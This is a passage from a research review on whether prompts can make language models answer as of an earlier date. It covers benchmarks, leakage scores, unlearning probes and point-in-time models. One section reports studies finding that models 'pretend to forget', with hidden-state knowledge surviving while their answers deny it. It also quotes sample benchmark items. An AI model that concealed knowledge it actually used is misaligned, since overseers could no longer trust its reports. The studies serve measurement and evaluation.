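| Factual | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (2020) | No | Yes |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "deepfake" mean? (2018) | An image or recording altered to misrepresent someone | No clear definition |
| Counterfactual | 689 | For what year is the Euro 2020 football tournament scheduled? (2019) | 2021 | 2020 |

For the Factual set, GPT-4o listed events since 1960 that changed the state of the world, in eight categories. It wrote ten questions at a time, for up to 15 rounds per category, with its earlier questions in the prompt to prevent repeats. The researchers had the questions reworded where necessary so that each could be answered yes or no. For the Semantic set, they collected new words and words with new meanings, some from GPT-4o and some from Merriam-Webster's Time Traveler, which lists words by the year they entered the language.

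The Counterfactual set started from more than 200 Wikipedia articles about events since 2000. GPT-4o identified disruptive events and other events that they affected, such as the pandemic and the Tokyo Games, then wrote questions about the affected events without mentioning the disruption. One question asks, from the standpoint of 2015, whether EU citizens can work freely in the United Kingdom in 2021. Another, based on the release of ChatGPT, asks from the standpoint of 2021 how Nvidia's share price will perform in 2023.

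The researchers removed questions whose wording overlapped too much with others. They then asked three models other than GPT-4o each remaining question without a cutoff, and discarded the question if none gave the later answer. Finally, they read the rest and removed ambiguous cases. Some faulty questions remained, including one that lists "yes" as the later answer to whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community. Greenland left in 1985, so "no" is right both today and at the question's cutoff of 1970.

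The researchers wrote two cutoff prompts. P1 tells the model that its memory ends on a given date and that it must assume it never learned facts from after that date, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". P2 allows the model to think step by step internally but forbids it to reason about anything that emerged after the date. Both require an answer without explanation.

For the Factual and Counterfactual sets, the model chooses between the earlier and later answers. It succeeds if its choice under the cutoff differs from its choice without one. In the Semantic set, the model writes a definition, and a separate program turns the definition into a vector. Let m_old and m_new be the vectors for the word's earlier and later meanings. The score of a definition d is

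S(d) = cos(d, m_old) / [cos(d, m_old) + cos(d, m_new)],

where the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. The model succeeds if S is higher for its definition under the cutoff than for its definition without one. This is a low bar. Suppose a model's ordinary definition of "TikTok" has a similarity of 0.2 to the sound of a clock and 0.8 to the video platform, so that S = 0.2. If the similarities under the cutoff are 0.3 and 0.7, S rises to 0.3 and the model succeeds, although it is still mostly describing the platform.

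### Success rates by model

Across DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the average success rate was 82.5% on the Factual set, 70.0% on the Semantic set and 19.2% on the Counterfactual set. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Factual (P1 / P2) | Semantic (P1 / P2) | Counterfactual (P1 / P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.841 / 0.846 | 0.667 / 0.667 | 0.723 / 0.701 |
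| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 0.899 / 0.887 | 0.568 / 0.617 | 0.478 / 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.816 / 0.764 | 0.578 / 0.571 | 0.152 / 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | 0.855 / 0.865 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.144 / 0.201 |

The choice of prompt made little difference. The reasoning models did far better than the others on the Counterfactual set but about the same on the Factual set, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o on the Semantic set.

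The two DeepSeek models make the most informative comparison because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. They were trained on the same text about the pandemic, but R1 moved to the earlier answer more than four times as often as V3. The later facts in V3's weights can't fully explain its failures, since R1 started from the same weights. This supports Zhang's claim that leakage depends on how a model uses its knowledge.

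### What the gap between the sets shows

The researchers conclude that a prompt can suppress knowledge of later events when a question asks for it directly, but is less effective when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. Their results are consistent with this conclusion and with several other explanations.

The earlier answers in the Factual set were usually written down at the time. While TikTok was available in India, many people wrote about using it there, so a model can recall the earlier answer from its training text. The same is true of some Counterfactual questions, because the organisers of the Tokyo Games and Euro 2020 had published their schedules. But in 2015 few people had reason to write that EU citizens would be free to work in the United Kingdom in 2021, so a model has to infer this by assuming that the rules of 2015 will continue. For Nvidia, the expected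 answer is "gradual growth", a forecast that a well-informed person could have disputed. A model might therefore fail because it doesn't make the inference, even if it could have set the later fact aside. R1's advantage over V3 fits this explanation, although telling an ordinary model to reason step by step can make it leak more.

The later answer, 2021, is itself a later fact. The Tokyo question doesn't mention the pandemic, but it does ask for the year of the Games, and in this it resembles the question about TikTok in India. A model could answer it correctly by rejecting 2021 as too recent, without considering the pandemic. If it answers 2021, it has failed to set aside the fact that the question asks for, but this doesn't show that it had forgotten the pandemic and kept only its effect.

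Testing for that would require two questions about the same event with the same cutoff. For example, one could ask a model with a 2018 cutoff whether there is a disease called COVID-19, and then what year the Tokyo Games take place. If it answered no to the first question and 2021 to the second, it would have forgotten the cause but not the consequence. The three sets don't contain such pairs. They cover different events and periods, so some of the gap may come from differences in how familiar or difficult the questions are.

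The scoring rule adds further ambiguity, because success means only that the answer changed. For the Tokyo question, there are four possible patterns.

| Without cutoff | With cutoff | Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2020 | Success | The model recalled the schedule, counted four years from 2016, or just switched to the other option |
| 2021 | 2021 | Failure | It couldn't set 2021 aside, didn't work out 2020, or took the question to be about what really happened |
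| 2020 | 2020 | Failure | It didn't know about the delay or went by the name "Tokyo 2020" |
| 2020 | 2021 | Success | It changed its answer in the wrong direction |

A model that picked one of the two options at random under the cutoff would change its answer half the time. The ordinary models changed theirs only 19.2% of the time on average, so they were consistently keeping their first answers rather than guessing. R1's 70% to 72% is well above the rate for random choice. But o3's 48% to 53% is close to that rate, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether o3 reasoned its way to the earlier answer in half the cases or had no consistent preference.

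In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed some of this ambiguity. They kept only the Factual and Counterfactual questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which rules out the last two patterns. They also restored the four answer options that GPT-4o originally wrote for each Counterfactual question, and scored the answers in two ways. The soft score counts any answer except the later one, while the hard score counts only the expected earlier answer. All the results below are for P1.

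| Model | Factual | Counterfactual, soft | Counterfactual, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.567 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.514 | 0.390 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.616 |

In the original study, GPT-4o scored 0.144 on the Counterfactual set with the same prompt. The gap between its Factual and Counterfactual scores shrank from 71 points to 14 on the hard score and 8 on the soft one. The extra options to switch to might explain some of the rise in the soft score, but not the rise in the hard score, which accepts only one option in four. The filtering probably matters too, since the original rule counted a model as failing whenever it gave the earlier answer both times. All three models still did worse on the Counterfactual questions than on the Factual ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers select and score the questions.

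The difference between the soft and hard scores measures how often a model dropped the later answer without giving the expected one. The difference was 6 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Llama. Asai and colleagues raised the scores of all three models by having them restate the cutoff before answering.

Even the hard score depends on whether the expected answer was knowable at the cutoff. One question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected earlier answer is Morocco, and the later answer is Equatorial Guinea, which took over when Morocco sought a postponement because of Ebola. But the cutoff year is 2010, and the Confederation of African Football didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model using only knowledge from before 2010 could at best guess. "Morocco" is the right answer if one supposes that there was no Ebola epidemic, but it is temporal leakage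 if the model should rely only on earlier knowledge.

### Prices, dates and lists in ExAnte

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by defining temporal leakage separately from accuracy. It distinguishes leakage from memorisation, which means only that the model holds a fact that became known after the cutoff. Leakage requires memorisation, but memorisation alone isn't a fault. It also distinguishes leakage from ex-ante reasoning, which means answering only from knowledge available before the cutoff, whether or not the answer is right.

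A model that predicts in 2018 that the Games will take place in 2020 is therefore reasoning correctly, even though the prediction turned out to be false. Liu and colleagues compare leakage to hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know how it turned out.

Their benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Questions | What the model has to do | What counts as leakage |
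|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 1,757 | Predict a large technology company's share price one year after the cutoff | A price within 3% of the real one |
| Event dates | 304 | Give the exact date of an unforeseeable event after the cutoff | The correct date |
| Wikipedia facts | 630 | State five facts about a topic | A fact in the latest version of the article but not in the version from the cutoff |
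| Research papers | 98 | List notable papers in a field from the cutoff year | A paper that first appeared on or after the cutoff date |

For the first two tasks, Liu and colleagues began by asking for the price or date without a cutoff, and left out questions that the model got wrong. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. The table gives the percentage of answers with leakage, first with a basic prompt and then with an added instruction not to use later information. For Wikipedia facts and research papers, an answer counts as leakage if it includes even one item from after the cutoff.

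| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event dates, cutoff one week before | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event dates, cutoff one year before | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Research papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

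An accurate forecast could count as leakage on the share-price task, but luck can't explain these results. With the basic prompt, 43% of GPT-4o's answers and 54% of Claude's were within 0.1% of the real price a year later.

The added instruction greatly reduced leakage of share prices but hardly affected the lists. The event-date results also show that a later fact can be hard to suppress even when the question asks for it directly. One question tells the model that it is 11 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off Italy. The only correct response is "I don't know", but GPT-4o answered 13 January. Unlike the questions in the Factual set of *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, this one has no earlier answer for the model to fall back on, and its wording implies that the ship ran aground.

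Models leaked more when the cutoff was close to the event. Asai and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred. With P1, the model correctly denied the event 67% of the time when the cutoff was the event's year, and 75% when it was nine years earlier. The model could date all 900 events, so its errors didn't come from gaps in its knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that models estimate when things happened from which things their training text mentions together, which is too crude to separate events a few days apart.

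The research-paper task requires this kind of precision because the cutoff falls within the year the question asks about. With a cutoff of 1 July 2018, a list of notable papers from 2018 shouldn't include the paper that introduced the influential language model BERT, because it appeared that October. If a model ignored the cutoff, about half of the papers it listed would be too late. With the added instruction, the share was about 34% for all three models, so the cutoff had only a small effect.

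A low leakage rate can also mean that the model has stopped giving useful answers. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the predicted share prices with professional analysts' forecasts. With the added instruction, the average gap between Gemini's predictions and the forecasts rose only from 78 to 85 dollars, but GPT-4o's rose from 72 to 491 dollars. GPT-4o may have avoided the right price by giving arbitrary numbers.

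GPT-4o's answers may instead have been far from the analysts' figures because it successfully ignored later stock splits. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20 for 1 in mid-2022, which cut the price of one share to about a twentieth. A forecaster in late 2021 who didn't know the splits were coming would have predicted prices in the thousands of dollars, and GPT-4o may have done the same. The averages are consistent with both this explanation and the less favourable one.

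Asking a model to check its own answer for information from after the date, and revise it if necessary, was often the most effective method. It reduced Claude's leakage on event dates with a one-week gap from 60.3% to 2.7%, and Gemini's from 97.4% to 20.0%. But the method relies on the model knowing when things happened. On the research-paper task, about 80% of GPT-4o's answers contained leakage. In 294 checks, it reported leakage 44 times and no leakage 161 times, and the remaining checks failed.

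### Whether models only pretend to forget

Li and colleagues describe cutoff prompts as acting on what a model says, not on what it knows. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked for this difference inside the network. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to respond to a pair of markers in the prompt. If the markers enclose "Paris" and the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should answer "forgot". If they enclose "Japan", it should answer "Paris". The training minimised

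L = −Σ log P("forgot" | u, q) − Σ log P(r | u, q),

where u is the marked item, q is the question and r is its normal answer. The first sum covers questions about the marked item, and the second covers all others. On new questions about real authors, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 said "forgot" when it should in 85% of cases and answered correctly in 80% of the cases where it should.

Takashiro and colleagues then used the logit lens, a method for reading a model's intermediate states as if they were its output. It takes the hidden state h_l at layer l and applies the step that normally turns the final state into word probabilities:

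softmax(LN(h_l)·W_u),

where LN rescales the state and W_u is the matrix that gives each word a score. For the Eiffel Tower question with "Paris" marked, the middle layers already pointed to "Paris", and "forgot" became the top word only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

To measure this, they counted the layers in which the correct answer was the most likely word. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.42, but it is unclear how large this effect is. Their formula adds up layers, so 0.42 would mean less than one layer per question. If they also divided by the number of layers, it would mean about 13 of the 32 layers.

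A score of zero isn't evidence of erasure either. Training only the last layer doesn't change what the earlier layers compute, so it can't remove information from them. Yet when Takashiro and colleagues trained only that layer, nearly all the scores were 0.00, which they took as a sign of more aggressive forgetting. The logit lens must therefore miss information that the earlier layers still hold.

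The experiment also didn't test an ordinary cutoff prompt. The models had learned from training examples to say "forgot" about a named item, which is easier than reconstructing what someone would have believed in 2018. Takashiro and colleagues included an instruction without training as a baseline, and it scored zero. However, they told the models only that they would be unable to answer, and counted only the word "forgot" as correct. They couldn't examine closed models such as GPT-4, since the logit lens requires access to a model's internal states.

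Later research found a similar gap, after unlearning, between what a model answers and what can be decoded from its intermediate states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder, called a probe, to produce answers from those states. When asked the year of a party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model that had undergone unlearning with NPO wrongly answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

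They also proved that a model can hold information that never affects its output. The last step computes a score for every word from the hidden state R, as z = WR + b. Suppose that R contains a component αv, and that W turns v into the same number λ for every word. The component then adds αλ to every score, and this cancels out when the model converts scores to probabilities:

e^(zᵢ + αλ) / Σ e^(zⱼ + αλ) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

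R therefore contains the information in α, but the answer doesn't show it. Unlearning can create such a direction by changing W. A prompt can't change W, so the proof shows that hidden knowledge is possible but not that cutoff prompts produce it.

Probes can also mislead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write out answers in the usual way, ten simple features of the visible text can predict whether an answer is correct at least as well as a probe. A controlled test in the same paper found some hidden knowledge. The model read about an ant moving on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct; the position alone gave no clue. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where chance is 0.50. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

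A supporter of simulated cutoffs can accept that later facts remain inside the model, since the method isn't meant to erase them and the model can still answer convincingly as if from an earlier date. Finding "Paris" in a middle layer is a problem only if it affects the answer. A more relevant test is whether stating a date changes all the behaviour that should depend on it.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this with grammar. They told models what year it was, then compared two measures of the year that the models were working with. One was the year that a model gave when asked. The other came from its choice of verb after phrases such as "In 2010 there". A model that takes the year to be 2005 should continue with "will", while a model from the 2020s would continue with "was".

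Researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on examples whose prompts stated the current year, then tested it with 351 different years. The model gave the stated year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. When told that it was 2005, it still treated the years up to 2019 as past. Larger models did better only in some cases. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both always gave the stated year when asked, but the 9B model's verb tenses matched it in 1.1% of cases and the 27B model's in 53.3%.

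A model's verbs show which years it treats as past, although verb choice is a much simpler habit than forecasting, and stating the year isn't quite the same as forbidding later knowledge. In most of these models, the prompt changed the year the model stated but not the years it treated as past. Editing the weights of OLMo2-1B didn't fix this either. ROME changed the stated year but hardly affected the verbs. MEMIT, applied to the verbs, brought them to within six years of the target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

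## The view that only a model that never learned the later facts is free of them

Economists who study forecasting want to know what a model would have predicted if it had never seen the outcome, and they argue that they can't find this out by instructing a model that has seen it. Supporters of simulated cutoffs require only that a model answer convincingly as if from an earlier date.

### Why good and bad forecasts are equally uninformative

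Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state the argument formally. Let I_t be the information available at time t, and I_all that information plus everything that came later. Training on I_all produces the weights θ, and the same training procedure applied to I_t alone would have produced different weights, θ_t. If δ is the rule that turns weights, a question Q and an instruction P into an answer, the researcher wants

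δ_θt(Q), the answer of a model that never saw the later text,

but gets

δ_θ(Q, P), the answer of a model that saw it and received an instruction to ignore it.

Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as of 2006 and asks whether American house prices will fall within three years. A yes may be based on warning signs that were public in 2006 or on training data about the crash. A no may be a real forecasting error, but the model may also draw on training data about the crash and imitate the optimistic forecasts of the time. Neither answer shows what the model whose training stopped in 2006 would have predicted. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the constrained answers do not rule out any possible value of δ_θt(Q). The same applies to a model fine-tuned to forget, unless researchers can inspect what changed inside it.

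The proof shows only that a model's answers can't establish whether it followed a cutoff instruction. It doesn't show that a model can't follow one. The proof also makes no assumptions about how models behave. A researcher who assumed, for example, that models never imitate other people's mistakes could learn something from a wrong answer.

If a model states a fact that it could only have remembered, it has memorised that fact. Failing to state the fact is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because another prompt might still bring it out.

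### Tasks that later knowledge can and cannot affect

The problem matters only for some tasks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if both sets of weights would give the same answer, δ_θt(Q) = δ_θ(Q). To test this in practice, they ask whether a human analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It would not change for counting the words in a document or copying out the profit it reports, but it would for forecasting.

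Models can also fail at tasks that seem to require only reading. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call an article about that year's housing market optimistic, while a model that has read about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Asking a model to list the risks in a 2007 conference call with investors raises the same problem, because knowledge of later events affects which remarks look like risks. The article and the call contain nothing from after 2007, so the later knowledge comes from the model's weights. *Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier framework by economists, is more optimistic and treats training leakage as something researchers can manage through their choice of model and research design.

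Researchers often hide names, dates and figures so that the model can't tell which company or period a text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with the opening statements of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by small companies. From a transcript that contained little more than unspecified increases in sales and backlogs, it correctly named Ethan Allen, the first quarter and 2018. Hiding names worked better for short texts. From single headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

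### What GPT-4o recalled under a cutoff instruction

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested cutoff instructions directly. They told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for American economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, all of which were in its training data. The table shows how often it was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%, as it did in about half the quarters. The system message holds a developer's standing instructions, and the user message contains the question.

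| Where the instruction appeared | Accuracy up to 2010 | Accuracy from 2011 | Answers from 2011 | Refusals from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

For quarters after the model's real cutoff, accuracy was 40%. The paper's introduction reports only the 98% result and concludes that such instructions don't work in practice. That result and conclusion apply to the version with the instruction only in the system message. When the question repeated the instruction, the model mostly declined to answer. It answered 13 questions and got 9 right, but 13 answers are too few to distinguish this from guessing. The model's behavior may be genuine restraint or an act, and by the paper's own argument we can't tell which.

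The results for the S&P 500 share index are harder to dispute. For each day, the researchers asked for the closing value and told the model to use no information from later than the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%. This proves little, because the index often moves that much in a day and the model was allowed to use the previous close. But the model also got the direction of the move right 69.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for days after its real cutoff. In another test, covering 2009 to 2023, the researchers told the model to use nothing from after 2015. The average error was 0.05% for dates up to the end of 2015 and 0.03% for later dates.

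Nobody can forecast a share index years ahead to within 0.03%, so the model must have been recalling these values. This inference assumes a limit on how accurate a forecast can be without knowledge of the outcome, an assumption that isn't part of the formal proof. Most forecasting questions have yes-or-no answers, and no such limit exists for them, because a good forecaster and a model that remembers the answer could both be right.

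Many researchers who use language models in finance don't mention the problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, economists' term for using information from after the date of a forecast.

### Forecasts before and after the real cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, published by Li and colleagues in January 2026, tests cutoff instructions on yes-or-no questions by comparing simulated ignorance with true ignorance. It uses resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, numbering 470 according to the text and 477 according to the abstract. About 200 resolved before April 2024, the earliest stated training cutoff of the nine models tested, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 or so resolved after January 2025,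 the latest cutoff, so none had. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

Each model gave a probability p for each event, and the researchers computed the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Without any instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

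Three of the nine models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. With the cutoff instruction, their average gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the gaps rose to 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues conclude that this training makes models better at forecasting but worse at simulating ignorance.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues ran three checks:

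- **Human forecasters.** Predictions that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but 0.13 is about the size of their gap without the instruction. With the instruction, it averaged about 0.07, which is still six times the human difference.
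- **A second model.** Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fell before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 and after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could have seen.
- **Each model's own cutoff.** GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 around January 2025. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models should have got worse at the same time.

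### How recent knowledge can look like leakage

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie challenged the practice of comparing scores before and after a cutoff. A model has more information about the period near the end of its training, and this information becomes less useful for later events. It can therefore forecast an event from that period better than a later one, even if the outcome was not in its training data. They call this effect recency, and distinguish it from forecasting skill and from leakage, which they define as memorised information about the outcome.

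To show that recency can mislead, they gave five leading models questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, then compared scores on the earlier and later halves. No outcome should have been in the training data, yet four of the five models showed a pattern that an auditor would normally read as leakage. They did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to human forecasters.

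This demonstration depends on the documented cutoffs being accurate. Kong and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify them, and *FinCutBench* measured cutoffs up to four months later than OpenAI stated, so some of the supposed recency could be leakage. Zhang and Stadie checked this by scoring all five models over a common period, and the gaps disappeared together, which supports their reading.

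Their proof uses a simple decomposition. Let g be the time from the model's cutoff to a question's resolution, negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff, and let x be the question's difficulty. The average error we observe, m, is the error an honest forecast would have had, m₀, minus the reduction due to leakage, L:

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g), with L ≥ 0 before the cutoff and L = 0 after it.

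After the cutoff, m₀ equals m, so we can observe it. Before the cutoff, we observe only the difference between m₀ and L. Because recency can change m₀ in any way over time, we can't infer its earlier values from the later questions. For any t between 0 and 1, an earlier m₀ of m + t(1 − m) fits the data equally well. The average leakage can therefore be anything from zero to the average of 1 − m. If a model's Brier score on the earlier questions is 0.11, leakage may have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.89. More questions would give a better estimate of m but wouldn't narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either, because leakage and recency could offset each other.

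A small amount of leakage can also have a large effect. If memory pulls an honest forecast, h, part of the way towards the outcome, y, the model answers p = (1 − w)h + wy. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)², so leakage removes a share w(2 − w) of the honest score. For an event that happens, an honest forecast of 40% scores 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of 75%. An instruction that halved the pull of a fully remembered outcome, from w = 1 to w = 0.5, would therefore remove only a quarter of the benefit of remembering it.

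### Measuring leakage against a clean reference

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid events from the training period when later knowledge could affect the answer. Zhang and Stadie agree that scores alone aren't enough, but argue that leakage can be estimated with one suitable piece of outside information.

A known cutoff can provide that information. If accuracy without leakage changes smoothly over time and memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, then a sudden rise in error at that date must mean that leakage had lowered the error before it. This identifies leakage near the cutoff but not for much earlier questions.

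It can also be a matched clean control, a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes and whose honest accuracy changes over time in the same way. If Δ is the rise in a model's error from the earlier questions to the later ones, leakage is

B = Δ(tested model) − Δ(control).

If the tested model's error rises by 0.07 and the control's by 0.05, recency accounts for 0.05 of the tested model's rise and leakage for 0.02. The two models needn't be equally good, but a very weak control may make little use of recent knowledge. Its error would then hardly rise, and the tested model would appear to leak. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* instead tests statistically whether a forecast's apparent skill depends on memorisation.

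Zhang and Stadie deliberately created a leak to check their estimates against a known answer. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base further on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news reports that stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's reports. Both copies therefore gained recent background, but only one learned the answers. The number of reports per question varied from 0 to 64.

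With no reports, the copies scored about the same. The leaky copy's advantage was about 0.01 with one report and 0.063 with 64. Around the artificial cutoff, the leaky copy's error jumped by 0.052, while the clean copy's rose by 0.012. The jump overstated the leakage, which averaged 0.024 per question. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaky copy leaned towards "no" in general, which made it worse on the later questions. The experiment supports the method of looking for a jump, but it doesn't show that recency can look like leakage, because the clean copy's overall gap was only 0.001. The evidence that it can comes from the five leading models.

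Zhang and Stadie then looked for leakage in models whose training they didn't control. None of four leading models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other families. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the control, five models that had looked better on earlier questions showed no significant leakage. These tests could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leakage estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose to 0.055, as they had expected from a poorly matched control.

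A third comparison did find a leak in GPT-5.5. Its control was a set of forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes were known, so leakage could not have affected them. GPT-5.5's advantage over the control fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff, and the result assumes that the documented cutoff date is accurate to within about a month. The method also detected leakage in older models on programming problems, where there was already other evidence of contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a significant jump at their own cutoff and at no other date tested.

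### What remains of the January result

Zhang and Stadie don't discuss *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but its main comparison is the kind they reject. The models may have done better on the earlier questions partly because they knew more about the surrounding events. The remaining 52% of the gap therefore doesn't measure how much the models remembered about the outcomes. Even if all of it were leakage, the models wouldn't necessarily be using half of what they remembered. If they had originally recalled every outcome perfectly, a pull of only w = 0.31 would leave 52% of the benefit.

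The design has another weakness. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast every question as of 1 January 2023. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, but the later ones were at least two years away, so they should be harder even for such a model. The human scores don't rule this out, because Metaculus users forecast each question when it opened.

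Some of the evidence for leakage still holds. The instruction also ruled out background news from 2023 and 2024, so a model that used it was not simulating ignorance, even if it didn't remember the outcome. Two of the checks also resemble the methods that Zhang and Stadie recommend. In the comparison with GPT-5.1 as a control, DeepSeek's error rose by about 0.09 from late 2024 to the later questions, while GPT-5.1's rose by less than 0.01. But DeepSeek's training data extended several months past GPT-5.1's, so it may have known more about late 2024 without remembering the outcomes. The jumps at each model's own cutoff are better evidence, although quarterly averages can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep decline.

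The claim about reasoning models is the least secure. It is based on three models, and a better forecaster may also make better use of recent background, which would widen its gap without any leakage. But recent background can't explain how GPT-4o recalled the S&P 500 to within 0.03%. Cutoff instructions fail to suppress some memorised facts, but the January study doesn't establish how much those facts improve forecasts.

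### Models that stop at a date

A point-in-time model avoids these problems because it supplies the answer that Lopez-Lira and colleagues say is missing, δ_θt(Q), but it is difficult to train one that is good enough to be useful. ChronoGPT (2025) is a series of models with 1.5 billion weights and yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions. It acknowledged that restricting the training text limits their performance and offered them mainly as a benchmark for measuring look-ahead bias.

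Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each, one per year from 2013 to 2024. Each model used about 100 billion tokens of training text and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. In July 2026, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026) released PIT-4B, with yearly versions for the same period. It has 4 billion weights and used a trillion tokens of training text. The table shows Kelly and colleagues' comparison of the latest versions with ordinary models on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

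| Model | Weights | Date-limited training | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Yes | 43.9 | 52.5 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yes | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | Yes | 72.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | No | 62.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | No | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | No | 76.0 | 72.1 |

Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance "very little". That is nearly true of HellaSwag but not of science questions. Across seven tests, PIT-4B averaged 58.1, about the same as Gemma 3 1B (58.5) and well below Gemma 3 4B (69.2). All of these models are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. As Zhang and Stadie point out, researchers can't test a different model to find out how well a particular frontier model forecasts.

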